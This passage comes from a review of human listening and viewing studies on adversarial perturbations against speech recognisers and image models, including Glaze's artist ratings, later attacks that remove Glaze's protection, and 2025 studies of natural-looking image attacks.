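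Qin and colleagues also tested recordings that had to work despite the echoes of a simulated room, where neither of the attacks above ever succeeded. A version with an ℓ∞ budget, optimised over many random rooms, succeeded 63% of the time, but listeners heard noise in all of its recordings. Adding the masking penalty reduced that share to 83% but also lowered the success rate to 50%. Listeners who compared the two versions directly found less distortion in the one with the penalty 91% of the time. The reduction in audible distortion therefore came partly from accepting a lower success rate, and the two versions again differed in both the distortion measure and the formulation.

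Listeners' answers also depend on what else they hear. In the room experiment, they reported noise in 6% of clean recordings, compared with 19% in the first experiment. Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the contrast with obviously noisy examples, so percentages from separate listening tests are not directly comparable.

Some recent speech attacks still rely on a simple loudness limit. *TransferBreaker* (2026) keeps the perturbation's energy at about 1/500 of the speech's. Its recordings scored 0.97 out of 1 on an automatic measure of intelligibility, but only 3.0 on a measure of sound quality with a maximum of 4.5. The paper attributes the quality score to a steady hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words, where no speech masks it.

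*GhostWord* (2026) warns that such energy ratios do not directly reflect perception. It tested 20 listeners on a related threat, in which an attacker plants altered words in a system's training data. Given three candidate words and "none" as choices, the listeners identified the altered word 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### Glaze and the artists' ratings

Glaze is a tool that adds a perturbation to an artist's images before publication, so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, first make a copy of each artwork in a different style. They then look for a perturbation δ that gives the original nearly the same internal features as the copy, by minimising

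‖Φ(copy) − Φ(x + δ)‖₂² + α · max(0, LPIPS − p),

where Φ computes the features and p is the perceptual budget. The penalty applies only beyond p, as in LPA. Unlike a classifier attack, Glaze has no boundary at which it suddenly succeeds. Moving the features closer to the copy always lowers the objective, so the search has a reason to use its whole budget, and the choice of p largely determines the size of the change.

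To choose p, Shan and colleagues showed 1,156 artists three pairs of original and altered artworks each, and asked whether they would post the altered version. At p = 0.03, 94.3% were willing, and at 0.05 more than 92% were. At 0.2, where the change is clearly visible, 32.8% were willing. These answers measure tolerance rather than visibility, since many artists explained that they would accept visible damage to keep their style from being copied. More than 80% said they already used watermarks or low resolution.

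Artists also compared imitations with the original art and rated how well the protection had worked. Without Glaze, 4.6% rated the protection successful. With it, the share was 93.3% at p = 0.05, 95.9% at 0.1 and 96.1% at 0.2. Reducing the budget from 0.2 to 0.05 lowered that share by less than three percentage points, while nearly three times as many artists were willing to post the result. Protection must fall steeply somewhere between 0.05 and zero, but Shan and colleagues give no protection rating for 0.03, so it is unclear where.

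The target of the perturbation mattered more than these changes in budget. At the same LPIPS level, an adapted version of Fawkes, an earlier tool against facial recognition, had a protection rating of only 41.0%. It moved the features towards a random artwork by another artist, so it used part of its budget to change the picture's subject as well as its style. Shan and colleagues did not compare their penalty with projection, so it is unclear from their ratings which would hide the change better.

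The protection was much weaker in later tests than these ratings suggest. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate ten artists using images protected by Glaze and two similar tools. Merely training the generator with a different standard script markedly reduced Glaze's protection.

They then removed much of the remaining protection with simple processing, such as adding random noise and enlarging the image with an upscaling model. When Shan and colleagues tested compression followed by upscaling, more than 85% of artists still rated the protection successful. Replacing the compression with noise made the processing more effective because the upscaler had been trained to remove noise.

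Hönig and colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk compare these imitations with ones made from unprotected art, and concluded that all three tools were easy to bypass. They had set each tool to its strongest protection, so the failure did not come from too small a budget. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues argue that the artist is still at a disadvantage, because an imitator can choose a new method after the protected image is online.

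### Image studies from 2025

Some newer attacks set no limit on pixel changes and try to make them look natural instead, for example by recolouring a wall. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six of these attacks with 346 participants and more than 34,000 ratings. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if people's average rating of how modified its images looked was within 0.2 points of the rating for real photographs. None of the six met this standard.

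A hard budget might not have helped. Fazlija and colleagues note that some attacks of this type have a norm budget but apply it to a compressed representation of the image inside a generator. A small change there can alter many pixels, so the budget does not limit the visible difference.

*IAP* (2025) reports a much better result for adversarial patches, which confine the change to one region of the image. Its 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, compared altered images with clean ones. They spotted IAP's patches 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the MPGD baseline. IAP both chooses a less noticeable place for the patch and optimises its contents differently, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from each change.
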